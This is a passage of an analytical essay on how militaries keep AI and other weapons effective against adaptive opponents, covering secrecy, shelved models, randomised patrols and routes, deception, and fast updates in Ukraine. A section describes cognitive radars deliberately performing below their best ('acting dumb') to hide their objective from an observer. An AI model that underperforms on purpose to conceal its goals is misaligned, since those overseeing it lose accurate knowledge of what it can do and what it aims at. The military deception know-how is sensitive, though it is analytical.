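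Figures from the Canadian official history support O'Dell. The Government of Canada's *Into the Electronic Age, Hamburg and After* reports that 47 of 622 bombers (7.6 per cent) failed to return from a raid on Berlin on 31 August 1943, less than six weeks after Hamburg. In a raid three nights later, the rate was 6.3 per cent. According to the RAF's own studies, losses of 7 per cent over three months would make a bomber force ineffective.

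German pilots had found a way to fight without the radar that Window confused. In a tactic called Wild Boar, they flew over the city and looked for bombers silhouetted against the fires. Other aircraft dropped flares to help them. Window still gave some protection, since bombers that strayed outside the cloud of foil suffered most. The Berlin figures also overstate the German recovery somewhat, because the flight was long and 17 of the 47 lost aircraft were obsolete Stirlings.

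More aircraft and crews were lost because of the delay. In the last five months of 1942, Bomber Command was losing about 4.5 per cent of its aircraft on each raid, or 45 in every 1,000 sorties. Cutting that rate by a third would have saved 15 aircraft and their crews in every 1,000 sorties.

But if Germany had adapted as quickly in 1942 as it did in 1943, Window would have brought those savings for only a few months before its effect faded. By waiting, Britain had those months when its bomber force was larger and Germany's was less able to retaliate. That supports Churchill's judgement that Britain released Window at about the right time, although he had presided over the delay and had reason to defend it.

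### Limiting where the proximity fuse could go

A proximity fuse contains a small radio that sets off a shell near its target, so the gunner does not need a direct hit. American air force commanders feared that Germany would recover one, copy it and use it against Allied bombers. Allen reports for the Warfare History Network that the Allied Combined Chiefs of Staff forbade using the fuse anywhere the enemy could recover one.

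At first, this meant firing shells with the VT fuze only over deep water, according to WW2DB's *VT fuze file photo*. The same source says Britain had learned how a German magnetic mine worked after recovering one. On 5 January 1943, the cruiser USS Helena became the first ship to down an aircraft with the new shells when it hit a Japanese dive bomber near Guadalcanal, according to NavWeaps.

The Pentagon refused to let Allied field artillery use the proximity fuse for most of 1944, in case the Germans copied it or learned to jam it. General Eisenhower protested, and his artillery first used it that December in the Battle of the Bulge, according to Citizendium's *Proximity fuze*.

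Limiting where the fuse could be used, rather than when, let the Navy use it for nearly two years and gain experience with little risk of capture. An owner could do the same with an AI recogniser. Ukraine's AI-aimed guns in Kyiv stay in the city, whereas every attack drone carries its software towards the enemy. An owner with a particularly good model could put it on guns and interceptors at home and give the attack drones a less valuable one. This would disadvantage the troops at the front, as restricting the fuse disadvantaged Eisenhower's gunners.

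WW2DB also reports that the fuse's makers discovered how easily an enemy could defeat it and hid this from their own side, keeping it even more secret than the fuse itself. Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime research, believed the armed forces would never use the fuse if they knew. The gamble worked, but a commander who does not know that a system is easy to counter cannot judge when to risk using it or what to do when it fails.

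### Keeping spare models on the shelf

An owner can also hold back entire models in case someone steals the one in use. Zhang and colleagues call these shelved models. The owner divides its training data into parts, trains a separate model on each part, and fields one of the models. If it has good reason to think an enemy has obtained the fielded model's weights, it switches to a shelved model, which the enemy knows much less about.

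The method's drawback is that each model learns from less data. Zhang and colleagues trained three models, each on a third of the data, then attacked them without inside knowledge. The models labelled only 10 to 12 per cent of the altered pictures correctly, compared with 18 per cent for one model trained on all the data. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the method may be advisable only when theft of the weights is very likely.

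The full model scores 8 per cent against an attacker who has its weights. Dividing the data raises the owner's score by 2 to 4 percentage points if the model is stolen, and lowers it by 6 to 8 points if it is not. On these figures, dividing the data is worthwhile only if the chance of theft is above roughly 60 to 80 per cent and the owner would notice the theft.

The same experiments suggest that a better spare would be a model of a different design trained on the same full set of data. A thief with the stolen model would then be in much the same position as the attacker who had the training data but not the design. The classifier was twice as accurate against that attacker as against one who had its weights. Zhang and colleagues did not test such a spare, but it would avoid the main drawback of dividing the data.

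### Untested systems and untrained crews

*Article Review 145* (Holmes, 2020) argues that a weapon kept completely secret is likely to underperform when it is finally used, and may not work at all, if its crews never practise with it under realistic conditions. For example, before the Second World War the US Navy kept its magnetic torpedo exploder so secret that submarine crews had almost no chance to try it. The exploder failed so often in combat that in June 1943 the Pacific Fleet ordered crews to disable it.

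AI systems held in reserve are probably more likely than most equipment to fail when they are first used. Engineers can test an unused image-recognition system on stored images and their own vehicles, but not on the enemy's vehicles as they will look in the first week of a war. Its operators will not know which mistakes to expect, so they may trust it too much or switch it off after one bad error. The owner also gives up the data it could have collected by using the system.

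These drawbacks make waiting less valuable, but it can still be the better choice. Suppose that, for lack of testing, the special mode in the earlier jammer example has a 30 per cent chance of failing each time its owner uses it in war. With a persistence of 95 per cent, the value of saving it falls from 30.3 to about 21, which is still nearly twice the 10.8 from using it every year. With a persistence of 60 per cent, the two policies were equally good without this risk, so the risk makes regular use better.

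Secrecy also affects people who never operate the equipment. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) describes American war games in which players learn only that a secret capability exists and will work. One organiser called such capabilities "magic pixie dust". Officers who know a capability only from such games can't plan around its limits. Green and Long estimate that very few people know about all of America's secret programmes, and those few are senior and busy.

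### When revealing a capability deters

A hidden capability can't discourage an enemy who has never heard of it. Green and Long take their title from the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union builds a machine that will automatically destroy the world if anyone attacks the country, but keeps the machine secret, so it deters nobody. Announcing a secret capability may not help, because rivals have good reason to doubt the claim. Demonstrating it is more convincing but may show them how to counter it.

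Green and Long (2020) conclude in *Conceal or Reveal?* that states are more likely to reveal a capability when they could duplicate it and when they doubt that the rival can produce a countermeasure.

Two Cold War cases show why a state might keep a capability secret or reveal it. In the early 1980s the United States allegedly had a programme called CANOPY WING to disrupt the Soviet system for commanding its forces, including nuclear ones. The Soviet Union could probably have fixed the weaknesses fairly easily, so the United States had good reason to keep the programme secret. But after the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, the United States published intercepted radio conversations to expose Soviet lies about the incident. It had other ways of listening, and it could expect the Soviet air defence forces to resist an expensive overhaul of their communications.

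Exposing a capability can weaken it, as happened with the American ability to track Soviet missile submarines. The United States kept this ability secret in the 1960s for fear that the Soviet Union would build quieter submarines. A spy ring then gave the secret away, and the United States took years to recover part of what it had lost.

Some owners try to show what a capability does while hiding how it works. Holmes recommends this, and the United States apparently did it with stealth aircraft in the 1980s, letting the Soviet Union learn that they worked but feeding it false technical information. In 1988 the CIA reported no evidence of a Soviet system that could counter the aircraft. This is only weak evidence that the deception worked, since stealth would have been hard to counter even with accurate information. In *Selective Disclosure*, Mahnken notes that partial disclosure can also make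 a rival spend money defending against something it only half understands.

A state may still prefer secrecy even when it could easily prove its strength. Lindsey's *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War* (2015) models a state that can either reveal a secret military option and bargain, or hide it and fight. Suppose the state would win a war 40 per cent of the time if the enemy defended the wrong place, but 20 per cent if it defended the right one. An enemy who knew about the option would have to guess where to defend, and the state would win 30 per cent of the time. Revealing the option should therefore get the state about 30 per cent of the disputed territory without a war. If the state is confident of surprising the enemy, it does better by hiding the option and fighting, as long as its losses from war are worth less than 10 per cent of the territory's value. Secrecy can therefore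 make war more likely even without pressure to strike before the advantage fades.

By these tests, the United States gave up little when it publicised the Maven targeting software. Iran could learn from the publicity that the United States can strike 1,000 targets in a day, which may deter it, but it could learn very little about how to make a particular launcher harder to find.

Deciding whether to reveal or hide the recognition model in an attack drone is harder. Its owner can replace it, which favours revealing it, but an opponent who understands it may be able to counter it cheaply. The model is also hard to demonstrate convincingly. A video of a drone destroying a parked tank shows only that the software worked once, in conditions its owner chose. A rival would be more impressed by a test on the rival's own vehicles, but would also learn which vehicles the model misses.

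## Making behaviour harder to predict

A military that cannot keep a system in reserve can still try to use it so that the opponent learns little, or can do little with what it learns. Game theorists usually start with the example of a patrol that has too many places to guard.

### One patrol and two sites

Suppose a fuel depot is worth 6 to an attacker and a bridge is worth 3. The owner has one patrol, which can guard one site each night, and an attack on a guarded site fails. If the patrol always guards the depot, an attacker who notices will hit the bridge, and the owner loses 3. Alternating between the sites is worse, because an attacker who knows the sequence will wait for a night when the patrol is at the bridge and hit the depot, and the owner loses 6.

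The owner can do better with a mixed strategy, which means choosing among actions at random with fixed probabilities. If the patrol guards the depot with probability p, the attacker wins 6(1 − p) on average by attacking the depot and 3p by attacking the bridge. The attacker will choose the target with the larger average, so the owner does best by making the two equal at p = 2/3, where the attacker wins 2 on average from either target.

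More study does not help the attacker. Even if it knows the exact probabilities, it still wins only 2 on average, because they do not reveal where the patrol is tonight. But the probabilities have to reflect what the sites are worth. A coin toss is harder to predict than a two-thirds chance, but it leaves the depot unguarded half the time, and the owner loses 3 on average.

Randomising does worse than a fixed patrol until the attacker learns the fixed patrol's habit. A new attacker would probably go for the depot, and a patrol that never left it would stop every such attack, whereas the mixed strategy loses 2 per attack on average. Once the attacker learns the habit, the fixed patrol loses 3 per attack. The fixed patrol is therefore better overall only if more than a third of the attacks come before the attacker learns. This makes randomising most useful against an opponent who learns quickly.

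The mixed strategy fails if the attacker can see where the patrol is at that moment. An attacker who has to strike on a given night will hit the unguarded site and win 2/3 × 3 + 1/3 × 6 = 4 on average, and one who can wait until the depot is unguarded will win 6. Always guarding the depot would limit the loss to 3. If an attacker who can't wait sees the patrol on fewer than half of nights, randomising is still better than always guarding the depot.

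*Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers* (2026) makes the same distinction for computer networks, between attackers who know the defender's latest move exactly, those who have only a probabilistic belief about it, and those who know nothing.

An attacker who sees whether one site is guarded can also learn whether others are. *Security Games with Information Leakage* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2015) gives an example with two guards and four sites, here called A, B, C and D. At A and B, the owner gains 1 if an attack fails and loses 2 if it succeeds. At C and D, the owner gains 2 if an attack fails and loses 1 if it succeeds. If A and B are each guarded two-thirds of the time, and C and D one-third each, the owner breaks even on average whichever site is attacked.

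Now suppose the attacker can see whether A has a guard. If the guards always work as a pair, at A and B or at C and D, the attacker can tell where both are by looking at A, and the owner's average result falls from 0 to −4/3. The best plan keeps one guard permanently at A and sends the other to B five times in nine, and to C and D twice in nine each. The average result is then −1/3, because the attacker learns nothing by looking at A. An owner who knows which part of a system the opponent can watch may therefore do best to keep that part constant and randomise the rest.

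### Security games in the field

Researchers call models of this kind security games. The defender commits to a mixed strategy, and the attacker studies it and then picks a target. In *AI for Social Impact*, Perrault, Fang and colleagues (2020) review 12 years of such work, including several systems that they and their collaborators built for American police and security agencies.

Los Angeles airport adopted the earliest of these systems, ARMOR, in August 2007. It schedules vehicle checkpoints on the roads into the airport and dog patrols in the eight terminals, favouring the places where an attack would do most harm. *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems* (Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2010) reports that police had previously run one checkpoint a day, left it in place all day, and rotated its location in a fixed order. Anyone who recorded the locations for long enough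 could have predicted the next one.

In the developers' mathematical model, three dog teams on ARMOR's schedule protected the airport better than six teams sent to terminals with equal probability. That comparison assumes that attackers behave the way the software models them. Taylor and colleagues also report laboratory games in which volunteers planned attacks, and ARMOR's schedules again did better than schedules based on equal probabilities.

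The results at the airport itself are harder to interpret. In January 2009 police found firearms at seven stops, including one with 22 guns, and Perrault and colleagues write that seizures of guns and drugs rose significantly after ARMOR arrived. But a bigger budget had also let the police run several checkpoints at once, which would find more guns even on a predictable schedule. No one can count the attacks that ARMOR deterred, either. The police kept using it for ten years, which shows at least that they thought it was useful.

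The US Coast Guard began using a similar system, PROTECT, in Boston in 2011 and later in New York and other ports. Before then, its Boston patrols had peaked on one day of the week and dropped on another. The weekly dip disappeared under PROTECT, and crews reported more illegal activity in the port even though no boats had been added. The crews had also received better guidance on how to patrol, so the new schedule may not fully explain the increase in reports.

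Random schedules can look broken to the people who follow them. During a 60-day test of PROTECT, Coast Guard staff asked whether the software had a fault, because no patrol had started at 4 a.m. or 4 p.m. If a program draws one of 24 starting hours at random each day, any given hour has about an 8 per cent chance of never coming up in 60 days, so on average about two hours will be missing. A commander who fills such gaps makes the schedule easier to predict.

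The best field test took place on the Los Angeles metro, where officers check tickets. The first patrol schedules failed because late trains and medical emergencies kept interrupting the officers, so the researchers built a version that allowed for interruptions. In a 21-day trial in 2013, officers using this version caught significantly more fare evaders than the usual patrols did. *Human-Agent Decision-making* (2016) describes the trial as the largest field evaluation of security games by duration and number of officers.

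Few fare evaders study patrols for weeks, and the trial did not test whether they could learn to avoid the randomised ones. The extra catches may have come from sending officers to busier places rather than from randomness. These projects show that an organisation can run a randomised schedule at little cost, but not how well it would work against a determined opponent who collects data for months.

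### Unpredictable routes

Unlike a patrol, which makes one choice a night, a reconnaissance drone makes hundreds of small choices on the way to its destination. Researchers usually model this as a Markov decision process, in which the drone chooses a move at each position and chance may affect where it ends up. The drone's decision rule gives the probability that it picks each move from each position.

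One approach is to make the whole path as hard to guess as possible. The standard measure of unpredictability is entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each path. A planner that uses four routes equally often has an entropy of 2 bits. One that takes one route 97 times in 100 and each of the other three once has about 0.24 bits. *Entropy Maximization for Markov Decision Processes Under Temporal Logic Constraints* (Savas, Ornik and colleagues, 2018) shows how to compute the decision rule with the highest entropy that still completes a task with a probability the owner chooses. The task might be to reach one area without ever entering another.

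The owner can therefore make a drone less predictable without lowering its success rate, but its trips take longer. A drone free to wander can always add another detour, so in some settings entropy has no upper limit and the owner has to cap the length of the trip.

Endless tasks such as guarding a perimeter need a different measure, because total entropy grows for ever unless the behaviour eventually becomes fixed. Chen, Li and Yin (2022) point out in *Entropy Rate Maximization of Markov Decision Processes under Linear Temporal Logic Tasks* that the earlier method therefore produces a robot that starts unpredictably and ends up completely predictable. They instead maximise the average entropy per step, while ensuring that the robot completes its task with probability one. This guarantees that a robot that has to keep returning to a site will do so, but it sets no limit on the time between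 visits. In the experiments by Ward and colleagues, long gaps between visits made randomly moving patrol robots easy to beat.

### Giving an observer less information

An opponent may want to know the decision rule rather than the next path. Karabag, Ornik and Topcu (2018), in *Least Inferable Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, look for the rule that an observer would find hardest to estimate. They measure the information in one observed move as

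1/Σ p(1 − p),

where the sum covers all the places the move could lead. The larger this number, the more accurately an observer can estimate the probabilities. Two equally likely exits give 2, while a 90:10 split gives about 5.6. If the robot always takes the same exit, the number is infinite, because a single look is enough.

The method minimises the expected total over all the moves an observer sees, while keeping the probability of reaching the destination above a set level. Each random move reveals less, but a robot that wanders at random makes more moves that the observer sees.

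Karabag and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot crossing four regions joined by bridges. The robot always reached its destination, making about 82 moves in view on average, and it randomised only among moves that took it closer. However, it left each region by the same bridge, which would help someone plan an ambush. When the researchers added a penalty for predictable use of bridges, the robot varied its choice of bridge more, but its moves in view rose by 20 per cent, to about 98.

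Karabag and colleagues also compared their method with entropy maximisation on a smaller grid. The robots using the two methods behaved much alike when they had to finish quickly. With a limit of 60 or 120 steps, the entropy-maximising robot wandered through more of the grid, so the observer saw enough moves to estimate the robot's probabilities well, although the robot's path was still hard to guess. An owner worried about ambushes should therefore prefer entropy maximisation, while one worried about revealing the robot's decision rule should prefer their method.

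Neither method accounts for what the opponent could gain at each place. Both would result in a coin toss for the patrol with two sites, which loses 3 when the best mixed strategy loses 2. An owner who knows the stakes should use them to work out the probabilities and not worry much about hiding them. Hiding the probabilities makes more sense when they would reveal something else, such as which of several buildings the owner considers important.

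### Radars that mask their objective

An opponent may be able to infer an adaptive radar's objective from its responses. *How can a Radar Mask its Cognition?* (Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Berry, 2022) proposes that the radar deliberately respond slightly less well than it could, so that its responses no longer reveal its real objective. *Meta-Cognition. An Inverse-Inverse Reinforcement Learning Approach for Cognitive Radars* (2022) calls this "acting dumb".

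The earlier example of a radar dividing its time between two drones, with prices of 1 and 2 that swap on the second day, shows how much this can reduce performance. Suppose the radar's objective is the sum of the square roots of the two shares of its time, one of the forms that Pattanayak and colleagues use. Its best response is then to give 67 per cent of its time to the drone with a price of 1 and 17 per cent to the other, which scores 1.22. If it gives them 20 and 40 per cent instead, as before, its responses on the two days are inconsistent with each other, but the score falls by 12 per cent to 1.08.

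A smaller deviation reduces performance less. Giving the drones 33 and 33.5 per cent is just enough to create a contradiction and lowers performance by about 6 per cent. However, an opponent whose measurements contain errors might attribute such a small contradiction to noise.

The general method finds the cheapest deviation that hides the objective to a chosen degree. When the opponent's measurements are noisy, the radar chooses its responses to minimise

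Σₖ [u(βₖ*) − u(βₖ)] − λP.

Here u is the radar's objective, βₖ* is its best response on occasion k, and βₖ is the response it actually gives, so the sum is the performance it gives up. P is the probability that the opponent's statistical test wrongly indicates that the radar is not pursuing a fixed objective. A larger λ puts more weight on raising P.

In simulations with 50 occasions, the radar could confuse the opponent considerably with only small losses, though the losses grew as it hid more of its objective. For the same degree of masking, one objective required the radar to deviate about ten times as far from its best responses as another did. As λ becomes very large, the radar gives the same response whatever the opponent does, which hides its objective but loses the benefit of adapting.

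The method assumes that the opponent does not suspect masking and that the radar's owner knows how the opponent analyses its data. Both assumptions are optimistic when the opponent is an enemy intelligence service. Masking may also be unnecessary in many cases, since noise alone defeated the opponent's test in some simulations by Krishnamurthy and colleagues.

### Showing false habits

An owner can also try to mislead the opponent about how a system behaves. An air-defence battery might ignore low-flying drones for a month so that the enemy sends its next big raid in low, and then engage the whole raid.

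A false habit is convincing only if the owner really behaves that way, and one can estimate how much protection the owner gives up by doing so. The battery in the earlier example engages slow, low drones 80 per cent of the time. Suppose its owner wants it to look as if it engages only 50 per cent. An opponent who starts with even odds needs to see about 13 approaches, on average, to reach odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the false rule. Over those approaches, the battery would have to let through about four drones that it would otherwise have engaged. That may be acceptable if the drones are carrying cameras over empty fields, but not if they are carrying warheads towards a power station. The deception is also unlikely to work twice on the same opponent.

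Geist and Blumenthal (2019), in *Military Deception*, suggest a way to mislead an opponent without staging a particular lie. One side mixes computer-generated false signals into its real ones, so that the opponent never gets a clean set of examples to learn from and can't be sure what is true. Geist and Blumenthal expect AI to favour the side that hides, because that side has complete data about its own forces, while its opponent has only noisy and incomplete observations.

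Commanders have often avoided deception because it uses effort and equipment that could go directly against the enemy, and because if the enemy sees through it, the result is worse than having done nothing. For example, an opponent who recognises a false gap in air defences learns where the defender wants it to attack.

There is little field evidence on how effective planned deception is against an opponent who learns from data. *A Game-Theoretic Taxonomy and Survey of Defensive Deception for Cybersecurity and Privacy* (2017) lists successful uses of game theory in physical security, such as ARMOR, but reports difficulty identifying any in cybersecurity. ARMOR doesn't depend on deception, and newspapers and television stations described it.

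### Opponents who mislead a system that learns

A system that learns from its opponent's behaviour gives that opponent a reason to act deceptively. *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with one guard and two targets. Suppose the targets are a port, worth 3 to the attacker, and a rail yard, worth 1. The defender loses 1 if either is hit.

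If the owner knows these values, it guards the port about three-quarters of the time. At exactly three-quarters, the attacker gains 3/4 on average from attacking either target, so guarding the port slightly less makes the attacker choose the port. The owner then loses about 1/4 on average.

Now suppose the owner's software has to learn the attacker's preferences, and the attacker behaves as if the port were worth only 1. The software then guards each target half the time. The attacker keeps hitting the port, which is consistent with both its false and its real preferences, and wins 3/2. Its gain and the owner's loss are both twice what they were before.

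Gan and colleagues prove that an attacker in this type of game can always do best by making the defender adopt its maximin strategy, the plan that is safest if the attacker does whatever hurts the defender most. The defender could have worked out this plan without observing the attacker. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (2019) also studies attackers who consistently imitate someone with different preferences, and predicts that this will be the most common form of deception in practice because it is the simplest.

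The owner can respond by deviating slightly from what it has learned. If the software concludes that each target needs a guard half the time, the owner could guard the rail yard only 49 per cent of the time. An attacker who really valued the targets equally would then hit the rail yard. The impostor must do the same to keep up the pretence, and wins only 0.51, less than the 0.75 it would have won by behaving honestly. In randomly generated games, policies based on this idea significantly reduced the defender's losses.

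This defence relies on the attacker keeping up its pretence. Gan and colleagues leave out attackers who suddenly abandon it, since the defender would then realise it had been deceived. In a war, the defender may realise this too late. An enemy could send cheap drones at rail yards for a month, wait for the air-defence software to move batteries away from the port, and then destroy the port in one night.

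### Why armies want predictable weapons

A commander planning an attack needs to know what each weapon will do and when. Allied troops need to know which areas to avoid, and pilots need to know that their own side's batteries will not fire at them. The US military took Patriot offline in Iraq in 2003 because it had fired at aircraft on its own side.

The law of war also requires attackers to distinguish soldiers from civilians and take precautions to spare civilians, which they can't do with a weapon whose effects they can't foresee. In *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues quote a 2021 recommendation by the International Committee of the Red Cross to prohibit autonomous weapons whose "effects cannot be sufficiently understood, predicted and explained". They reply that the line would be hard to draw because predictability is a matter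 of degree. No military would want a completely unpredictable weapon anyway, and a highly unpredictable component may be acceptable if it can do very little harm.

Randomising can also be hard to justify after a failure. The best mixed strategy for the patrol leaves the fuel depot unguarded one night in three. If an attack destroys the depot on one of those nights, the commander will have to explain why a random number generator sent the patrol to a bridge worth half as much.

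### Predictable to the owner but not to the opponent

A system can be unpredictable to an opponent even when its owner knows what it will do. A patrol commander has the night's schedule even though a computer drew it at random. The owner can also choose a drone's route at random before take-off, check it, tell nearby troops and keep a record for any later investigation.

Some radars already make themselves harder to predict by changing frequency with every pulse. The radar can tune its receiver to the frequency it has just used, while a jammer's operator has to guess the frequency or spread the jammer's power thinly over the whole band. Radars operating close together can't choose frequencies completely at random, because they could interfere with one another. The rules that prevent this interference create a pattern that an enemy can look for.

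The same difficulty arises with troops. Anyone who needs to know tonight's routes might reveal them, and a drone that carries its schedule across the front might be captured with it. Drawing each route separately limits the damage, because the enemy then learns only one route from a captured drone rather than a month's worth.

The owner also has to choose carefully what to randomise. Varying routes, launch times, radio frequencies and the positions of batteries need not make a weapon's effects harder to foresee, provided every option would be safe and lawful by itself. Varying what counts as a target would make them harder to foresee, and a drone that treated ambulances as targets one time in 100 would also be illegal. Randomising only things like routes and launch times suits the law of war, but it doesn't change the recognition software. If a drone's model can't recognise trucks covered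 in whitewash, it will still miss them when the drone flies a random route.

An owner could load each drone with one of several models chosen at random, so that a disguise that defeats one model might fail against another. The owner would have to test every model, and the gain might be small. In the RAND experiment, alterations designed to fool one model usually fooled another trained for the same task.

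An opponent can also predict a system's behaviour better than its owner can. The ring attack on KataGo exploited a weakness that the program's developers did not know about but that Pelrine could trigger almost at will. Adding randomness to a military system does not fix such a weakness, and only more testing by the owner is likely to find it before the opponent does.

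## Changing the system faster than the opponent learns it

Holding a system back and randomising its behaviour both limit what an opponent can learn. An owner can also let the opponent learn and then make that knowledge obsolete by changing the system. The fourth premise of the erosion argument is that countermeasures arrive faster than the owner can make such changes.

### How much of the time a system works

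Suppose a new version of a drone's recognition software works well for L days before the opponent fields a countermeasure. The owner takes D days to notice the problem and F days to fix it. The opponent then starts work on the new version, and the cycle repeats. The software is effective for a fraction L/(L + D + F) of the time.

With L = 60, D = 20 and F = 10, the share is 67 per cent. If the owner takes 60 days to notice instead of 20, it falls to 46 per cent. Read literally, the fourth premise is true when L is shorter than D + F, which puts the share below half. The premise is therefore false for an owner who notices in 20 days and true for one who takes 60, even if both have equally good engineers and face the same enemy.

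| Improvement by the slower owner | Share of time effective |
|---|---|
| None (L = 60, D = 60, F = 10) | 46% |
| Fixes the problem instantly (F = 0) | 50% |
| Notices in 30 days | 60% |
| Notices in 20 days | 67% |

Noticing a failure a day sooner helps exactly as much as fixing it a day faster. But this owner can save only ten days by fixing faster, while a failure can go unnoticed indefinitely.

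An owner can avoid relying on detection by replacing the software on a fixed schedule. If countermeasures take 60 days, a new version every 90 days also keeps the system effective 67 per cent of the time, and one every 60 days would in theory keep it effective all the time. This works only if each version makes the opponent start again. Retrained versions of KataGo stopped the attack they had trained against and then lost to variations on it. If the opponent can adapt an old trick in 30 days, the system of the owner with D = 20 and F = 10 is effective only 50 per cent of the time.

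The formula also treats a countered system as useless. If the system instead keeps half its effect, the owner who takes 60 days to notice the counter still gets 73 per cent of the full effect on average.

### Noticing a failure

An owner who records the result of every flight can set up a statistical alarm. Suppose a drone normally hits its target on 60 per cent of flights, and the owner wants to detect a fall to 30 per cent. The alarm keeps a running score that never drops below zero. Each miss adds ln(0.7/0.4) ≈ 0.56 and each hit subtracts ln(0.6/0.3) ≈ 0.69. The owner investigates when the score passes ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9, which keeps false alarms to about one per 1,000 flights or fewer.

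Once a countermeasure has cut the hit rate to 30 per cent, the score rises by about 0.18 per flight on average, so the alarm goes off after about 38 flights. A unit that flies twice a day would take about 19 days to reach that number, but twenty such units that pool their results would take about one day.

Smaller falls in the hit rate take much longer to detect. An alarm tuned to a fall from 60 to 50 per cent needs about 340 flights. An opponent can exploit this by saving a trick for its most valuable trucks. If one truck in ten uses it, the overall hit rate falls only to 57 per cent, and the alarm needs about 3,700 flights, or three months for the 20 units together.

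The alarm also depends on knowing which flights failed. If a drone searches a road and finds nothing, the road may have been empty or the trucks may have been well disguised. Zhang and colleagues point out that this uncertainty puts the software's owner at a disadvantage against attacks meant to hide something, and they recommend having people monitor its output for patterns of failure.

Processing data close to the fighting can help forces notice changes sooner. *From Data to Victory* (Grossman and Goldman, 2026) describes a system that the US National Security Agency set up in Iraq in 2007 in response to roadside bombs. It combined intercepted signals with satellite images and reports from raids, and got information to troops in hours or minutes instead of days or weeks.

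### Fixing it

RAND's estimates, given earlier, were that developing a fix takes days to weeks, loading software takes hours and training people takes weeks. Suppose L and D are still 60 and 20 days. If development takes two weeks and the fix is only software, F is about 14 days and the system is effective 64 per cent of the time. If crews then need three weeks of training, F rises to 35 days and the share falls to 52 per cent. A slightly worse fix that crews can use without training may therefore be the better choice.

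In the radar test by Zhang and colleagues described earlier, a simulated reflector at the centre of each vehicle cut a recogniser's average precision from 57 to 32 per cent, and retraining brought it back to 56. Reflectors scattered at random around the scene had no effect.

Retraining can work, but this was an easy case. The researchers knew the trick and could simulate as many examples of it as they liked, and the reflector was always in the same place. They expect that a large enough reflector, or several together, could hide a vehicle completely, though they did not test this. Retraining could not help then, because the radar image would contain no trace of the vehicle.

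### What an owner learns from use

There is a good case that using a military AI system helps its owner more than the opponent. Engineers train an unused recogniser on old pictures and guesses about what an enemy will do. Once in daily use, it supplies pictures of the enemy's trucks with their current nets, paint and mud. Its mistakes are especially useful, because some occur in situations that nobody would have thought to stage on a test range. Crews also learn when to trust the software and when to take over.

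The owner also sees more of each event than the opponent. It can compare the camera picture, the confidence score and the result, while the opponent usually sees only the result. Krishnamurthy's radar calculations showed how many more observations an opponent can need because of this.

Suppose a model trained without combat data would hit its target 50 per cent of the time, and one trained with it 75 per cent. If countermeasures make the second model useless a third of the time, it still averages 50 per cent, as good as the first model if nobody countered it. But it averages only 35 per cent for the owner who takes 60 days to notice that it is failing. Combat data may not make up for the accuracy lost to countermeasures if the owner is slow to notice failures.

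The owner of an attack drone can also lose the most useful footage, because jamming tends to cut the video link just before impact, when a disguise or a sharp turn would take effect. *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (Kakissis, 2026) reports that both Russia and Ukraine use AI. When both sides use it, each can improve its own models while studying the other's.

### Ukraine's shared combat data

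Ukraine has gone further than any other country in making combat data available for training. Its battle-management system, DELTA, supplies most of the data for Avengers Labs, a platform on which approved companies train models for drones. *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*, published by Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, reports that the platform has five million labelled battlefield frames and that the ministry keeps adding more. A detection system trained on these frames processes more than 100,000 drone video streams a month and finds 70 per cent of enemy targets.

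Both figures need caution. Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day* quotes the defence minister as saying that the frames came from tens of thousands of flights. If there were 50,000 flights, each supplied an average of 100 frames, many of which will be nearly identical. The ministry does not explain how it measured the 70 per cent or how often the software marks something that is not a target. It can only have counted targets that somebody found, so a disguise that fooled both the software and people would not lower the figure.

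DELTA could also help Ukraine notice when a model stops working. The ministry says it records more than 6,600 hits on enemy targets a day, apparently by weapons of all kinds. If crews also recorded their misses and each drone's software version, data on even the 3,700 flights in the earlier example might take only days to collect.

Ukraine agreed to share battlefield data with Germany in April 2026 and with Britain on 24 August, according to Antoniuk (2026), in *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI*. Singsit (2026) reports in *Ukraine, Denmark agree on defence AI cooperation, Avengers Labs access* that Denmark signed a letter of intent in November that covers access to Avengers Labs. British companies cannot download the data, and Ukraine removes identifying details and delays its release to protect troops, according to Livingstone (2026), in *Ukraine’s deadly AI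 training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*. The delay makes sense, but it means a British model will be trained on a new Russian trick later than a Ukrainian one could be.

A second platform, Brave1 Dataroom, focuses on shooting down drones. It opened in January 2026 with ordinary and thermal images of Russian Shahed drones and other aircraft. By late November, more than 130 companies had used it to develop over 1,000 interception models, according to Компьютерное Обозрение's *Платформи Brave1 Dataroom та Avengers Labs об'єднають для створення AI-моделей*. The article also reports that Ukraine is merging the two platforms and says this will shorten the time it takes to turn combat video into updated software, but it does not say how long this takes now.

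### How fast updates reach the front

Ruzic (2026), in *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, gives the most detailed argument that the Ukrainian and Russian armies update their systems quickly. Ukrainian developers work close to the units that use their software and send out updates under fire. ZALA, the Russian maker of the Lancet attack drone, responds to operators' complaints within weeks. Western defence programmes, by contrast, typically take five to ten years.

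The comparison is somewhat unfair, because five to ten years is the time to develop and field a new system, while the Russian and Ukrainian figures are for changing existing ones. Ruzic notes that German companies already send software updates to Ukraine based on combat feedback. Elsewhere he puts the adaptation cycles of America's adversaries at six to 18 months, much longer than weeks. The Lancet upgrades he lists are mostly better antennas, warheads and video links, so they don't show how fast ZALA can retrain a model.

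Ukraine's recent results against jet-powered drones suggest that a defence can recover within months. Muchitsch (2026), in *How Russia and Ukraine Keep Revising Their Weapons*, writes that Ukraine intercepted 50–60 per cent of these drones at the start of the summer and has since raised the rate to nearly 80 per cent. The newer figure comes from a weekly military report on "Shaheds" and may include slower propeller-driven drones, which are easier to hit. The improvement may also have come more from new interceptors and guns than from updated software.

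One side can also lose its advantage without the other countering its AI. Grossman and Goldman write that Ukraine got around Russian jamming in 2024 with drones that used AI to track their targets, and that Russia regained the advantage in 2025 with drones controlled through fibre-optic cables. The cables solved the same problem by protecting Russia's drones from Ukrainian jamming, but they did not stop Ukraine's AI from tracking targets.

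### Retesting

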